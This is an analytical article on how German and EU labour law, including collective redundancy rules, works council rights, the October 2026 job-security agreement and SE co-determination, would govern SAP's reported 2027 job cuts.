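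The comparison covers the whole establishment. It includes everyone at the same level whose role the affected employee could take over, or whom SAP could move into the disappearing role. The employment contract must let SAP make the move by simple instruction, and the person moved must need only a short time to learn the new role. The reported quotas of up to 20% for some departments therefore could not alone determine who loses a job. If SAP closed a team of 40 developers at a large site, some of them might displace developers in other teams who had fewer points. How many would depend on the wording of their contracts and how specialised the work is.

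Age does not always count in an employee's favour. In December 2022 the Federal Labour Court allowed employers to give less protection to people who can draw a full old-age pension within two years of losing their job. In a large round of dismissals, an employer may also select within age groups to avoid losing most of its younger staff, but it has to show that this serves a balanced workforce.

Some employees have further protection. SAP would need the consent of the public integration office to dismiss a severely disabled employee. It would also need an authority's approval to dismiss someone who is pregnant or on parental leave, and such approval is rare. Works council members are almost immune from ordinary dismissal unless their establishment or department closes.

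### Performance ratings and the EU AI Act

Performance is not one of the four criteria, so SAP could not rank comparable developers by their latest rating and dismiss those at the bottom. But the Act lets an employer exempt people from the selection if it has a legitimate interest in keeping them because of their knowledge, skills or performance. SAP might use this exception for the only three engineers who understand an important piece of security software. It would have to explain why it needs each of them and weigh that need against the interests of the colleague it would dismiss instead.

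An employer may use the exception to protect strong performers, but not to select weak ones for dismissal. To dismiss someone for poor work, it must rely on that person's conduct or capacity, usually after a warning and with evidence about the individual.

If an AI system produced the ratings or proposed the names, the EU's AI Act could also apply. Its duties become stricter as the risk a system poses increases (Kittner and Deinert, 2026). Systems that employers use to evaluate staff or decide on dismissals count as high-risk. An employer must assign a competent person to oversee such a system and tell the affected employees and their representatives before using it.

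These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "Digital Omnibus" amendments move the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. SAP could therefore choose employees for dismissal in the spring or summer of 2027, before the duties applied. Older rules would still apply. With narrow exceptions, EU data protection law forbids employers to fully automate such a serious decision. Since 2021, the works council's right of consent to selection guidelines has expressly covered guidelines that an AI system draws up.

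The AI Act regulates the use of AI to judge employees, but it does not limit an employer's freedom to have AI do their work instead.

### What an agreed list of names would change

SAP could avoid much of the burden of proof if a works council agreed to attach a list of the employees SAP will dismiss (*Namensliste*) to a reconciliation of interests. Under section 1(5) of the Act, the court then presumes that urgent operational requirements justify the dismissals, and the employee has to prove that the work still exists or that SAP had another post. The court also reviews the social selection only for gross errors, such as leaving out one of the four criteria.

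In the example of the 50 developers, a developer on the list would have to show that the tool doesn't save enough hours to cut eight posts, rather than SAP first having to prove that it does. The developer would have far less access to the data than SAP. The presumption falls away only if circumstances change substantially after the agreement, for instance if SAP drops the AI project.

A works council does not have to agree to a list, and a conciliation board cannot impose one. A list would probably be worth more to SAP than anything else a council could offer in the negotiations, including speed, because weak evidence about AI would then matter much less. A council that signed one would be naming colleagues who had elected it, so it would presumably want a lot in return, such as fewer dismissals or higher severance. The lists that WirtschaftsWoche's insider described have no such effect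 unless a works council signs them as part of a reconciliation of interests.

### The hearing before each dismissal

Under section 102 of the *Works Constitution Act*, SAP must also hear the works council before each dismissal, even if it dismisses several hundred people at one site. It must give the council the person's details, the reason for the dismissal and the basis of the social selection. This duty applies even if there is an agreed list of names, and a dismissal without a proper hearing is void.

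The council has one week to respond to an ordinary dismissal. If it does nothing, that counts as consent. It can object on certain grounds, for example that SAP made a mistake in the social selection or could retrain the employee. SAP may dismiss the employee anyway, but a valid objection gives an employee who sues the right to keep working, on full pay, until the case is over. A court can release SAP from this duty, for instance if the claim has little chance of success or the objection was obviously unfounded.

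A well-argued objection may be worth more than a higher severance payment to employees who want to stay. It also changes SAP's calculation, because SAP saves nothing while an employee keeps working throughout a long lawsuit.

### Thirty dismissals in thirty days

Directive 98/59/EC requires employers in the EU to consult employee representatives and notify a public authority before they make collective redundancies. Germany carries this out through sections 17 and 18 of the Protection against Dismissal Act. The duties begin when an employer plans to dismiss the following numbers of people within any period of 30 calendar days:

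| Employees normally in the establishment | Dismissals that trigger the duties |
|---|---|
| 21 to 59 | More than 5 |
| 60 to 499 | 10% of them, or more than 25 |
| 500 or more | At least 30 |

At a site with 10,000 employees, 30 dismissals count as a collective redundancy, but only 500 or more count as an operational change, which requires the employer to negotiate a reconciliation of interests. SAP could therefore make a collective redundancy there without having to negotiate one.

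The authority is the local office of the Federal Employment Agency. *Merkblatt 5* (2025), the agency's leaflet for employers, states that dismissals are counted for each establishment and defines "establishment" broadly, as an organisational unit that need not be legally or economically independent. The units used for the count may therefore not match those that SAP's works councils represent.

Termination agreements count as dismissals if the employer prompted them, according to the municipality of Wellendingen's guidance for local businesses. If 30 people at one large site signed such agreements in a month, SAP would have to notify the employment agency even if it dismissed nobody. The law firm CMS advises employers to consider including members of the board of directors in the count as a precaution. Temporary agency workers count towards the size of the establishment but not towards the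 number of redundancies.

Before it notifies the agency, the employer must inform the works council in writing of the reasons for the dismissals, the period in which they will take place, the number and occupations of the employees it plans to dismiss and of those it normally employs, the selection criteria and the method for calculating severance. The two sides must then discuss how to avoid or limit the dismissals and soften their effects. The employer has to negotiate seriously but does not have to reach agreement, so the consultation gives the council no veto.

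### When the duty to consult begins

In *Junk* (C-188/03), a case from Berlin, the EU Court of Justice ruled in January 2005 that "redundancy" in the directive means the employer's declaration that it is ending the contract. Consultation and notification of the agency must therefore come before the dismissal letter. German courts had previously understood redundancy as the day employment ends, which allowed employers to issue dismissal letters first and notify the agency during the notice period, when consultation could hardly change anything.

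*Fujitsu Siemens* (C-44/08), from September 2009, is closer to SAP's situation because the parent and the employer were different companies. In December 1999, the parent's board backed a proposal to withdraw from a computer factory in Finland. The Finnish subsidiary consulted its employees, decided in February 2000 to end most of its operations and then dismissed about 450 of its 490 staff. The unions argued that the parent had made the decision before consultation began.

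The Court held that the duty to consult arises once a strategic decision in the group compels the employer to contemplate or plan collective redundancies, even if the employer does not yet have all the details. The duty falls on the subsidiary, and arises only after the group has identified which subsidiary the cuts will affect. The subsidiary must finish consulting before it dismisses anyone, even if the parent has ordered the dismissals.

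If SAP SE's executive board decided on 10,000 job cuts worldwide without dividing them between companies, its subsidiary SAP Deutschland might not have to consult yet. The duty would begin once the board gave SAP Deutschland a quota that it could meet only through dismissals. SAP Deutschland could not excuse gaps in the information it provided by saying that SAP SE had failed to supply it, because section 17 expressly rules out that defence. SAP SE's own employees work directly for the company making the decision, so the duty to consult about them could begin as soon as the board set such a quota for their departments.

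### What happens when the notification is missing, early or slightly wrong

Two German cases reached the EU Court because judges disagreed about the penalty for a faulty notification. The Second Senate of the Federal Labour Court had treated dismissals that followed one as void since 2012, but the Sixth Senate doubted whether this was proportionate.

In *Tomann*, a trading company with some two dozen employees became insolvent in 2020. The insolvency administrator never notified the agency before dismissing a man who had worked there since 1994, or afterwards. *Sewel* concerned a pilot at Luftfahrtgesellschaft Walter, an insolvent airline with about 348 employees. Its administrator notified the agency on 1 July 2020, which was too early, because consultation with the pilots' representatives ended only when the two sides concluded a reconciliation of interests between 15 and 20 July. The pilot's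 dismissal letter was dated 29 July, after the consultation had ended.

The Sixth Senate asked whether an employer could correct or supply a notification after the dismissal, whether it would be enough to delay the dismissal until then, and whether an error might be harmless if the agency had not complained. The Court answered no to all three questions on 30 October 2025, as the law firm Buse explains in *No relief for collective redundancies*. In the Court's reading, the directive's waiting period begins only with a proper notification, so a dismissal cannot take effect without one.

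The Federal Labour Court (*Bundesarbeitsgericht*) applied both rulings on the same day. In the pilot's case, *Urteil vom 1. April 2026* (2026), it declared the dismissal permanently invalid because an employer must finish consultation before notifying the agency. It noted that the EU Court had become stricter, since *Junk* had required employers only to *initiate* the two procedures before dismissing, while the new rulings require them to fulfil these duties. In its judgment on the trading company, the court reached the same result for a missing notification, but left open whether some errors might be too small to matter.

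On 25 June 2026, the Federal Labour Court upheld dismissals by an insolvent employer. The employer had told the employment agency that it would dismiss 34 people but dismissed only 31 or 32, as Baker Tilly reports. A number that is slightly too high does not automatically make a notification invalid, because the agency can still prepare to help the people affected, according to the National Law Review's *Minor Errors in German Mass Layoff Notices Do Not Automatically Invalidate Terminations* (2026). An understated number may not be equally harmless, since the agency would then prepare for too few people.

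These rulings give SAP a strong reason to complete the consultation on collective redundancies carefully. If it skipped or cut short that consultation, employees who sued in time would keep their jobs. SAP might owe compensation for skipping the separate negotiations on a reconciliation of interests, but the dismissals could stand. Employers usually hold both sets of talks together, so rushing one is likely to endanger the other.

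They also make a works council's signature more useful to SAP. SAP may end the consultation without an agreement if it has negotiated seriously and the talks have failed, but a court could later decide that it stopped too soon. The airline's agreement stated that consultation was complete. A similar clause at SAP would remove most of the doubt, provided that SAP notified the agency only after signing.

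To repair a mistake, SAP would have to file a valid notification and send new dismissal letters, and the notice periods would start again. If 1,000 employees earning €7,000 a month had sued, each extra month of employment would cost SAP up to €7 million in pay, less whatever they earned elsewhere. The pilot waited more than five and a half years for her final judgment, but most cases end much sooner, often with a settlement.

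An employee who wants to challenge a dismissal must sue within three weeks of receiving the letter. After that, the law treats the dismissal as valid, even if the employer never notified the employment agency.

### From an announcement in January 2027 to the end of employment

The table shows three possible timelines for dismissals at a large SAP site. In all three, SAP announces its programme in late January 2027, gives the works council full written information at the same time, and has no agreement that forbids dismissals for business reasons. In the third column, talks fail in the spring and a conciliation board tries to mediate. The end dates follow from the statutory notice periods, which are seven months after 20 years' service and four months after ten, each running to the end of a calendar month.

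| Step | Fastest possible | Agreement after three months | Talks fail, then conciliation board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation ends | Mid-February 2027 | End of April 2027 | End of August 2027 |
| Notification reaches the agency | Second half of February | Mid-May | Mid-September |
| Employees receive dismissal letters | By the end of February | By the end of May | By the end of September |
| Waiting period ends | Second half of March | Mid-June | Mid-October |
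| Job ends after 10 years' service | 30 June 2027 | 30 September 2027 | 31 January 2028 |
| Job ends after 20 years' service | 30 September 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 30 April 2028 |

The earliest date for an employee with 20 years' service is therefore 30 September 2027. SAP could meet it only if the works council needed barely two weeks for everything, which is very unlikely in a reorganisation of this size. The end of December 2027 is more plausible, though even that assumes fairly smooth talks. If SAP had already begun confidential consultations in 2026, it could meet the September date without rushing.

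Dismissals take effect no earlier than one month after the agency receives a valid notification, though the agency can shorten this waiting period or extend it to two months. The period limits only when a dismissal can take effect, so SAP could issue dismissal letters as soon as it had properly notified the agency. The waiting period hardly matters for long-serving staff, because a seven-month notice period would far outlast it.

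Talks with the works council would affect the date much more. Because notice periods run to the end of a month, an employee who received the letter on 1 June instead of 31 May would stay employed until the end of January 2028. Some contracts may also set longer notice periods than the statute, and those would apply. If SAP planned dismissals in several waves, it would have to repeat the notification for later ones, because each notification allows dismissals only during the 90 days after the waiting period.

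On this timeline, dismissals in Germany would save SAP little in 2027. SAP would pay employees with 20 years' service their salaries for most or all of that year, plus any severance. Newer employees have shorter notice periods and usually fewer points in the social selection, so they would probably leave first.

If the job cuts ran into 2028, a different dismissal law might apply to the best-paid staff. On 18 November 2026 the federal cabinet adopted a bill that would let courts end top earners' contracts in return for severance, even if the employer had no special ground. The bill has a twelve-month transition period, so the change could take effect in 2028 at the earliest, according to *Kündigungsschutzreform* (2026) on the business site business-on.de. *Kündigungsschutz für Gutverdiener* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the group in the ministry's earlier draft as employees with a very high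 fixed salary. That would probably exclude most of SAP's developers and salespeople, but it could make some senior managers and specialists easier to dismiss. Parliament had not passed the bill by early December.

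## The October 2026 job-security agreement and the dispute over what it protects

An agreement that SAP reached with its employee representatives in autumn 2026 may restrict dismissals in Germany far more than the statute does. Bloomberg and the business daily Handelsblatt describe it as a guarantee of employment until 2028, but the technology news service heise and IG Metall's Heidelberg branch describe it differently. If Bloomberg and Handelsblatt are right, SAP cannot normally dismiss the employees it covers for business reasons before 2029, whatever the company announces in January 2027. If they are wrong, the ordinary law on dismissals applies, and the agreement mainly affects how much money employees receive when they leave.

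The wording of the agreement would settle the question, but Cornelißen, who compared the press accounts, quotes no clause from it. He advises SAP's employees in Germany to ask their works council what the agreement promises. They should also be able to read it, because section 77 of the Works Constitution Act requires employers to make works agreements available in the workplace. The Act does not require SAP to publish the text for anyone else.

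### Four promises that people call a job guarantee

"Job guarantee" can mean at least four promises. They differ most in what happens to an employee who rejects every offer from the employer.

| Promise | What SAP would owe | Could SAP dismiss someone who refuses its offers? |
|---|---|---|
| No dismissals for business reasons | Employment and pay until the ban ends | No, unless the ban has an exception for refusals |
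| An offer of another post | Suitable work, on terms the agreement defines | Usually yes, once it has made a suitable offer |
| Retraining with pay maintained | A course, and the salary while it lasts | Usually yes |
| A fixed scale of severance pay | A sum calculated by formula | Yes |

The chemicals group BASF has an agreement for its Ludwigshafen site that rules out forced redundancies from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2028, according to People Matters' *In a rare labour pact, this firm commits to no compulsory job*. An employee whose job is cut in 2027 can decline a severance offer and stay on the payroll.

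SAP's agreement in Israel works differently. In future cost-cutting programmes there, SAP must seek voluntary retirements first, but may then lay off a capped number of people even if they want to stay. Those who leave receive generous severance of up to 33 monthly salaries plus bonuses, the Israeli trade union federation Histadrut reports in *The battle is over, SAP Israel workers secure landmark collective agreement*.

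Even a ban on dismissals can have gaps. It might cover only dismissals that end the employment, in which case SAP could still give notice and offer a new contract on different terms (*Änderungskündigung*). It might not protect people who refuse a reasonable alternative post, or might lapse if the company's results fall below a stated level. Employers can normally still dismiss people for misconduct.

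### Protection until 2028, or only until the end of 2026?

According to Bloomberg, the works council negotiated an employment guarantee in 2026 that lasts until 2028. WirtschaftsWoche reported the same, citing a Handelsblatt report from early October, and concluded that SAP would have to make any cuts in Germany through voluntary departures and early retirement, as in 2024.

heise rejected this on 26 November. In its account, summarised by Cornelißen, the phrase "employment security until the end of 2028" is wrong, and the existing works agreement on job security expires at the end of 2026. IG Metall Heidelberg had already criticised the new framework agreement on 1 October, under a headline saying that it protects severance payments but not jobs. The union's complaint was that the framework lacks an express ban on dismissals for business reasons and mainly regulates the amount of severance.

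These accounts may describe two documents, an older agreement that bans dismissals until the end of 2026 and a new framework that runs until the end of 2028 but only sets the terms on which people leave. Bloomberg and Handelsblatt would then have reported the end date correctly but misstated what the framework guarantees. This would explain the contradiction, but it is an inference, and the framework could still contain a clause that amounts to a ban.

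The German word for job security, *Beschäftigungssicherung*, may have added to the confusion. It is also the heading of section 92a of the Works Constitution Act, which only allows a works council to propose ways of saving jobs. An agreement with this word in its title could contain a strict ban on dismissals or no ban.

### How strong is the evidence for each account?

Each side seems to have several sources, but they may not be independent. WirtschaftsWoche relied on Handelsblatt, and Bloomberg may have too. heise published eight weeks after IG Metall and may have drawn on the union's criticism.

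IG Metall's claim is the most specific. Any SAP employee with access to the agreement could check whether it expressly bans dismissals, so the union would risk embarrassment if it had invented the gap. But the union has a motive to present the agreement unfavourably. IG Metall's *Nathalie Boulay zur Betriebsratsvorsitzenden SAP SE gewählt. Pro Mitbestimmung geht leer aus* (2026) reports that the works council of SAP SE elected Boulay as its chair on 30 April. She stood on a different list from Pro Mitbestimmung, the group aligned with IG Metall, which won nothing. If Boulay's council negotiated the agreement, the union was criticising the work of its rivals.

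The missing phrase may also matter less than it seems. If the framework stated that SAP would part with employees only by mutual consent, it would rule out dismissals for business reasons without naming them. German courts interpret works agreements much as they interpret statutes, starting with the wording and then considering the context and purpose. The negotiators' private intentions count only if the text reflects them. A statement to journalists that jobs were safe until 2028 would therefore not create a ban on dismissals.

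There is better evidence that the older agreement protected jobs. heise's *Like brushing your teeth*, an earlier report on SAP's plan for smaller annual job cuts, describes the agreement as running until 2026 and protecting the German workforce against redundancies. In July 2025 Eberhard Schick, then chair of the works council, expected only voluntary departures under that plan, according to dpa-AFX's *'Kulturwandel'* (2025). His expectation is consistent with a ban on dismissals, but it could also be explained by SAP preferring to pay people to leave.

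*SAP gibt keine Jobgarantie bei KI-Transformation* reports that Klein refused in December to guarantee employees' present jobs. His refusal does not help decide between the accounts, because he could have said the same with or without a ban on dismissals. Such a ban would protect people's employment but not their present work.

### What a works agreement binds SAP to

If the October framework is a works agreement with a valid ban, an ordinary dismissal that breaches the ban is invalid even if the work has disappeared and SAP has met every statutory condition. The employee must still sue within three weeks. Where a ban applies, the courts allow an employer to end the employment for business reasons only in extreme cases, such as when it would otherwise have to pay someone for many years without work to give them. Such a long period of pay without work would rarely arise under a ban that ends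 in 2028.

SAP could not simply cancel such a ban in January 2027. Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice, but a fixed-term agreement usually runs until its end date unless it allows early termination. SAP and the works council could, however, agree to change the ban. A later works agreement generally replaces an earlier one on the same subject, even if the new terms are worse for employees, and the employees affected have no vote. A promise in an individual employment contract is safer because a works agreement normally cannot override a contract term that is better for the employee.

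If the ban is effective, SAP would need the works council's consent to dismiss anyone for business reasons before 2029. The council could then ask for higher severance or a smaller programme in return for agreeing to exceptions.

### Which employees the agreement covers

The agreement's coverage depends on who signed it. An agreement between SAP SE and its own works council would cover only employees of SAP SE, not those of SAP Deutschland. Schick (2024), in slides on the Hans Böckler Foundation's website about how works council lists and unions communicate with SAP staff, reported that a newsletter went to about 20,000 colleagues at SAP SE and 5,000 at SAP Deutschland. Covering both companies would normally require either one agreement concluded by the group works council or a separate agreement at each company.

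SAP deals with the group works council on some subjects. For example, SAP's *Betriebsvereinbarung Hausordnung*, an agreement on house rules in Germany, requires the company to inform that council when it takes on or gives up premises. The agreement covers all SAP employees, including temporary agency workers, as well as guests. A coverage clause can greatly affect who is included, but this one is not evidence that the October framework has the same scope. A ban on dismissals would also do little for agency workers, because the agency employs them and SAP can send them back.

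A German works agreement on job security would not cover senior executives, whom works councils do not represent, or staff of SAP's foreign subsidiaries. If the reported figure of at least 10,000 cuts is right, a ban in Germany could therefore leave the worldwide total unchanged and shift more of them to other countries.

The agreement might still set conditions for the people it covers, such as being hired before a certain date or having a minimum length of service. Without such a clause, new employees would have the same protection as those who were there when SAP signed.

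### Does the older protection continue after 2026?

When a works agreement expires, some of its rules can stay in force until the two sides replace them. German lawyers call this after-effect (*Nachwirkung*). Under section 77(6) of the Works Constitution Act, it applies to matters on which a conciliation board could impose a decision. For example, if an agreement on monitoring software expired, SAP would still have to follow its rules until a new agreement or a board ruling replaced them.

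No conciliation board can force an employer to accept a ban on dismissals, so SAP would have agreed to one voluntarily. A voluntary works agreement has no after-effect under the Act, so if the older agreement does contain a ban and expires on 31 December 2026, the ban would normally end that night. If an agreement covers both monitoring and dismissals, its monitoring rules could continue after the ban on dismissals lapsed.

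The two sides can agree otherwise. In 1998 the Federal Labour Court accepted that a voluntary works agreement may contain a clause that keeps its terms in force after it expires. But the court does not normally treat such a clause as permanent. If later talks on a replacement fail, either side can usually ask the conciliation board for a binding decision. Such a clause could therefore protect SAP's employees in early 2027 while giving SAP a way to end that protection.

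Even then, the October framework might already have replaced the older ban. SAP could argue that both agreements concern job security and that the newer one governs the whole subject. Employees could reply that a framework about severance replaces only the older rules on severance. IG Metall's criticism would help the employees, because the less the framework deals with dismissals, the harder it is to argue that it replaced a ban on them. These arguments matter only if the older agreement has an after-effect clause, and no press account mentions one.

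The protection also depends on whether a ban forbids SAP to give notice before the end of 2026 or forbids employment to end before then. If it forbids only the latter, SAP could send a dismissal letter in autumn 2026 to an employee whose notice period ran into 2027. The reported announcement in late January would come after the older agreement expired, but this is weak evidence that SAP planned to wait for the expiry, since it also announced the 2024 programme with its January results.

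### One employee whose post disappears in February 2027

Suppose a developer has worked for SAP SE since April 2017 and earns €7,000 a month. SAP ends the developer's work at the end of February 2027 and offers retraining for another occupation or a termination agreement with severance, but the developer refuses both. SAP finishes its talks with the works council in the spring and could deliver a dismissal letter at the end of May. After ten years' service, the statutory notice period is four months.

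| What the agreements provide | Can SAP dismiss the developer in May 2027? | Earliest end of employment |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on giving notice until the end of 2028, as one version of the Bloomberg and Handelsblatt account | No | 31 May 2029 |
| The older agreement expires in 2026 and no new ban follows, as heise's account suggests | Yes, if it meets the statutory conditions | 30 September 2027 |
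| A new framework that sets severance but contains no ban, as IG Metall describes it | Yes, if it meets the statutory conditions and any in the framework | 30 September 2027 |
| The older ban continues under an after-effect clause | No, until the two sides or a conciliation board end the ban | Open |

If the agreement banned SAP from giving notice until the end of 2028, the developer could refuse both offers and stay. SAP could give notice in January 2029 at the earliest, and the notice period would run until the end of May. SAP would then have paid 27 monthly salaries from March 2027, or €189,000. If the ban only prevented employment from ending before the close of 2028, SAP could give notice in August 2028 and stop paying on 31 December, having paid 22 monthly salaries, or €154,000.

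Under the ban, SAP could still assign the developer other work that the employment contract permits and require training for it, such as a course on a new coding tool. A developer who persistently refused could eventually lose the job for misconduct. Retraining as a salesperson would normally go beyond a developer's contract, so SAP would need the developer's agreement. If the ban had an exception for people who turn down a reasonable alternative, a developer who refused one could lose the ban's protection.

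Without a ban, SAP could dismiss the developer if it met the statutory conditions. Refusing the retraining would weaken the developer's case, since SAP could show that it had offered a way to stay. But SAP would still have to offer any other suitable vacancy, even one on worse terms, unless the developer had made clear that they would not accept it under any circumstances.

If the dismissal held, SAP would pay seven monthly salaries from March to September 2027, or €49,000. Under IG Metall's account, the end date would be the same, but the employee would probably also receive severance. At a hypothetical rate of one month's pay per year of service, ten years' service would add €70,000.

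The developer might still receive that money after refusing the termination agreement. If the framework grants severance to everyone whom SAP dismisses for business reasons, the developer would become entitled to it on dismissal and could waive it only with the works council's consent. If the framework only regulates offers in a voluntary programme, the developer may get nothing from it after refusing the offer. A social plan negotiated for the 2027 cuts could still provide severance, but it could exclude anyone who had turned down a reasonable post.

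In this example, a ban on dismissals gives the employee 20 more months of employment, worth €140,000 in salary. An employee protected until 2029 would have good reason to reject a severance offer well below that sum unless another job was in sight. The dispute over the agreement therefore affects how much SAP has to pay for voluntary departures, as well as whether dismissals are legal.

### What the works council may have gained and given up

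If the older agreement banned dismissals and the new one does not, employees lost important protection in October. The works council may have had little choice, because it cannot force SAP to renew a ban. Without a new agreement, employees would have entered 2027 with only statutory protection and whatever social plan the council could negotiate under pressure. A severance scale could help people in smaller rounds of cuts, where too few employees leave for the council to force a social plan.

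But a scale fixed in advance can weaken the council's position later. The Federal Labour Court ruled in 1997 that an employer and a works council may agree a precautionary social plan for operational changes they can foresee only in outline. When a change covered by that plan occurs, the council has already used its right to a social plan and cannot ask a conciliation board for better terms. If the October framework is such a plan, SAP may already know what much of its German programme would cost per person. If the framework sets only minimum amounts, or does not cover a reorganisation as large as the reported one, the council could still demand more.

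SAP would have to negotiate over whether and how to make the cuts in either case. The Federal Labour Court does not accept a reconciliation of interests agreed before the employer has concrete plans for the changes, because the works council could not have influenced a plan that did not exist. The number of posts, the timing and the alternatives to dismissal would remain open for negotiation in 2027, even if the framework already settles severance.

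## Employee influence at group level: the SE works council, the supervisory board and other countries

The October 2026 agreement is a German agreement and cannot protect SAP's staff in Paris, Pennsylvania or Bangalore. Employees have some influence over the whole group through the SE works council and the supervisory board, but they cannot use either body to stop job cuts.

### The agreement SAP signed to become an SE

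Directive 2001/86/EC and the German law implementing it require a public limited company to negotiate with its European employees about their future rights before it can convert into an SE. A special negotiating body, with members from each EU country where the company has staff, represents the employees. The talks can last up to six months, or up to a year if both sides agree. The resulting agreement sets the employees' rights, but statutory fallback rules apply if the talks fail.

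When a company converts to an SE, the agreement on employee involvement must keep every element of that involvement at or above its previous level. Lawyers call this the "before and after" principle.

SAP signed its agreement on 10 March 2014, according to its corporate governance page. The agreement guarantees that employees keep half the supervisory board seats, even though the German Co-Determination Act, which requires this in companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, no longer applies to SAP.

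SAP's *Erklärung zur Unternehmensführung 2025*, a governance statement dated February 2026, mentions two other terms. At least two of the employee members must currently come from EU countries other than Germany, and one member of the executive board must be responsible for labour and social affairs. At the time, that was Gina Vargiu-Breuer, the chief people officer, whose department would presumably lead SAP's side of any talks on job cuts.

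The two sides can change the agreement. They added a supplement in 2019 because of Brexit and amended the agreement temporarily in November 2023, after two unions won a court case over supervisory board seats.

### What the SE works council can demand when jobs go in several countries

SAP's agreement takes precedence over the statutory fallback rules and may set different deadlines or grant further rights. The fallback rules are still a useful guide, because negotiators know that these rules would apply if the talks failed.

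Under these rules, management must report to the SE works council at least once a year on the state of the business and employment. It must also inform the council in good time about exceptional events, such as relocations, closures and collective redundancies, and provide the relevant documents. The council may then ask for a meeting and give an opinion. If management decides not to follow that opinion, the council can demand another meeting to seek agreement. The fallback rules do not require management to give written reasons for rejecting the opinion.

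A worldwide programme with quotas for several European countries would clearly fall within the SE works council's remit, and "in good time" would mean before SAP fixed those quotas. Normally, only the German councils would deal with a cut at one German site.

Suppose SAP planned to cut 1,200 posts in Germany, 300 in France and 150 in Spain. The French employee representatives would be entitled to details of the 300 French posts, but might not learn how SAP had divided the cuts among the countries. The SE works council could ask why France was losing a larger share of its staff than Spain, or propose that a Spanish team take over work that SAP wanted to move out of Europe. It would also have to report the outcome to employee representatives in each country. They could then compare what their local managers had told them, which may help them more than the SE works council's opinion.

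SAP could listen to all this, hold the further meeting and still carry out the original plan. No conciliation board can impose a compromise or a social plan at European level.

### The penalties for ignoring it

Under German law, a company that informs its SE works council late, incompletely or not at all risks a fine of up to €20,000. Deliberately obstructing the council's work is a criminal offence punishable by up to one year in prison. The fine applies to breaches of the statutory fallback duties, so it may not cover a duty that exists only in SAP's own agreement. In that case, the SE works council could ask a labour court to order SAP to provide the information.

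An SE works council would find it harder than a national works council to obtain a court order halting the cuts. German regional labour courts disagree on whether a national works council can stop dismissals during negotiations, and the legal basis for cross-border councils is even weaker. In 2011 Cologne's regional labour court refused to grant an ordinary European works council an injunction stopping a plant closure until the company had consulted it. An SE works council would probably face the same objection, because the legislature provided for fines but not for a right to halt the decision.

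A €20,000 fine is trivial for SAP. The greater risk is that failing to consult the SE works council would also show that SAP had withheld plans from its national councils, whose rights can affect whether dismissals are valid. Publicity may matter too. Heise reported that in 2025 the SE works council complained of a lack of clear communication about that year's smaller cuts.

### Why the new rules on European works councils do not reach SAP

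Although the press often calls SAP's SE works council its European works council, the two types of council have different legal bases.

| | SE works council | Ordinary European works council |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | Directive 2001/86/EC | Directive 2009/38/EC, revised in 2025 |
| How it comes about | Negotiations before the company becomes an SE | A request by employees, or management's own initiative |
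| If management rejects its opinion | A further meeting, under the fallback rules | A reply with reasons, under the fallback rules |
| Can the founding agreement cover supervisory board seats? | Yes | No |

The EU adopted the revision of the second directive in November 2025. Management will have to give a reasoned written response to a European works council's opinion before making its decision. Member states must also introduce penalties that deter companies, and consider criteria such as turnover when they set fines. They have until 1 January 2028 to write the changes into national law, and the new rules apply from 2 January 2029.

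The revision will not apply directly to SAP, even in 2029. Directive 2001/86/EC excludes SEs and their subsidiaries from the rules on European works councils unless the employees' negotiators chose not to negotiate an SE agreement or broke off the talks. SAP's employees concluded an agreement, so the exclusion applies to SAP. They could ask SAP to add the stronger rights to the agreement, or Germany could extend similar rights to SEs by law, but neither is likely before an announcement in January 2027.

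### Eighteen seats and a casting vote

The supervisory board has 18 members. SAP's (2024) articles of association provide that shareholders elect nine and the SE works council appoints nine under the 2014 agreement. According to SAP's governance statement, its European workforce elects the employee members, so the SE works council seems to appoint them formally after a vote.

The nine employee members of the supervisory board would not necessarily all vote against a reorganisation. SAP lists three of them as members of the SE works council: the council's chair, Andreas Hahn, and representatives from Belgium and Spain. A fourth, Eberhard Schick, belongs to the works council of SAP SE. But the nine also include SAP's chief security officer and its head of people transformation management, whose own jobs may involve carrying out a reorganisation.

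Even if they did, a united shareholders' side could defeat them with the chair's casting vote. If the chair takes no part in a vote, the deputy gets the casting vote only if the deputy also represents shareholders. The current deputy, Lars Lamadé, represents employees, so he would not get it. The nine employee members could then in theory outvote the eight remaining shareholder members, but an absent chair can prevent this by voting in writing.

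The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, has reason to take investors' worries about AI seriously. In *Message from Pekka Ala-Pietilä, Chairman, SAP Supervisory Board*, Ala-Pietilä (2026) told shareholders that SAP's share price had fallen by 13% in 2025, partly because of uncertainty about how AI would affect the software industry. We can't tell from this how he would vote on job cuts, but he would probably welcome a restructuring meant to address that uncertainty.

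### Does a restructuring need the supervisory board's consent?

The articles do not require the supervisory board's prior consent for job cuts, even for a cut of 9% of the workforce. They do require it for the group's annual plan, which includes the budget, and for large unplanned investments, major borrowing and acquisitions that cost more than 0.6% of the group's balance-sheet total.

The board might still have to vote, for two reasons. First, it can add types of decision to the list, and its governance statement refers to a separate catalogue of such decisions without giving the contents. Second, a large programme would affect the annual plan, and one as expensive as SAP's 2024 restructuring would be hard to leave out of the 2027 budget. The employee members would then probably see the cost, and could ask how many posts it covered, before the board approved the plan. This is an inference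 from the articles, as nobody has reported whether the board has discussed or approved any cuts.

The supervisory board's strongest power is over the executives. It appoints and dismisses them, negotiates their contracts and chooses the chief executive. SAP has announced that the board extended Klein's contract to April 2030, which suggests he has its support. The board must also choose successors to Alam and Saueressig as heads of product development and sales, the areas where the reported cuts would be concentrated.

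Employee members can influence these choices, and they hold four of the eight seats on the committee that prepares them, including Hahn's. The employees' side kept half of the supervisory board seats after SAP's conversion to an SE, but it now has less power to delay an appointment. Under the Co-Determination Act, an appointment needs a two-thirds majority in the first round of voting, and if it falls short, a mediation committee makes a proposal before the next vote. SAP's articles require only a simple majority, with the chair deciding a tie.

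Supervisory board members can inspect the company's books and must receive regular reports on strategy and planning, so they may learn of a programme before the works councils do. They must keep such information confidential. Hahn could therefore know about a plan as a board member but be unable to discuss it with the SE works council he chairs until SAP informed that council. SAP must still inform the SE works council separately, even though he sits on the board.

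### The court case over union seats

IG Metall and ver.di fought SAP for years over who may sit on the employee side of its supervisory board. Before SAP converted to an SE, the board had 16 members. Eight represented employees, and two of those eight seats were reserved for union representatives, according to the law firm FGvW. Employees filled these two seats in a separate ballot, choosing among candidates the unions had nominated. A union official from outside SAP could therefore win a seat without competing against well-known SAP employees.

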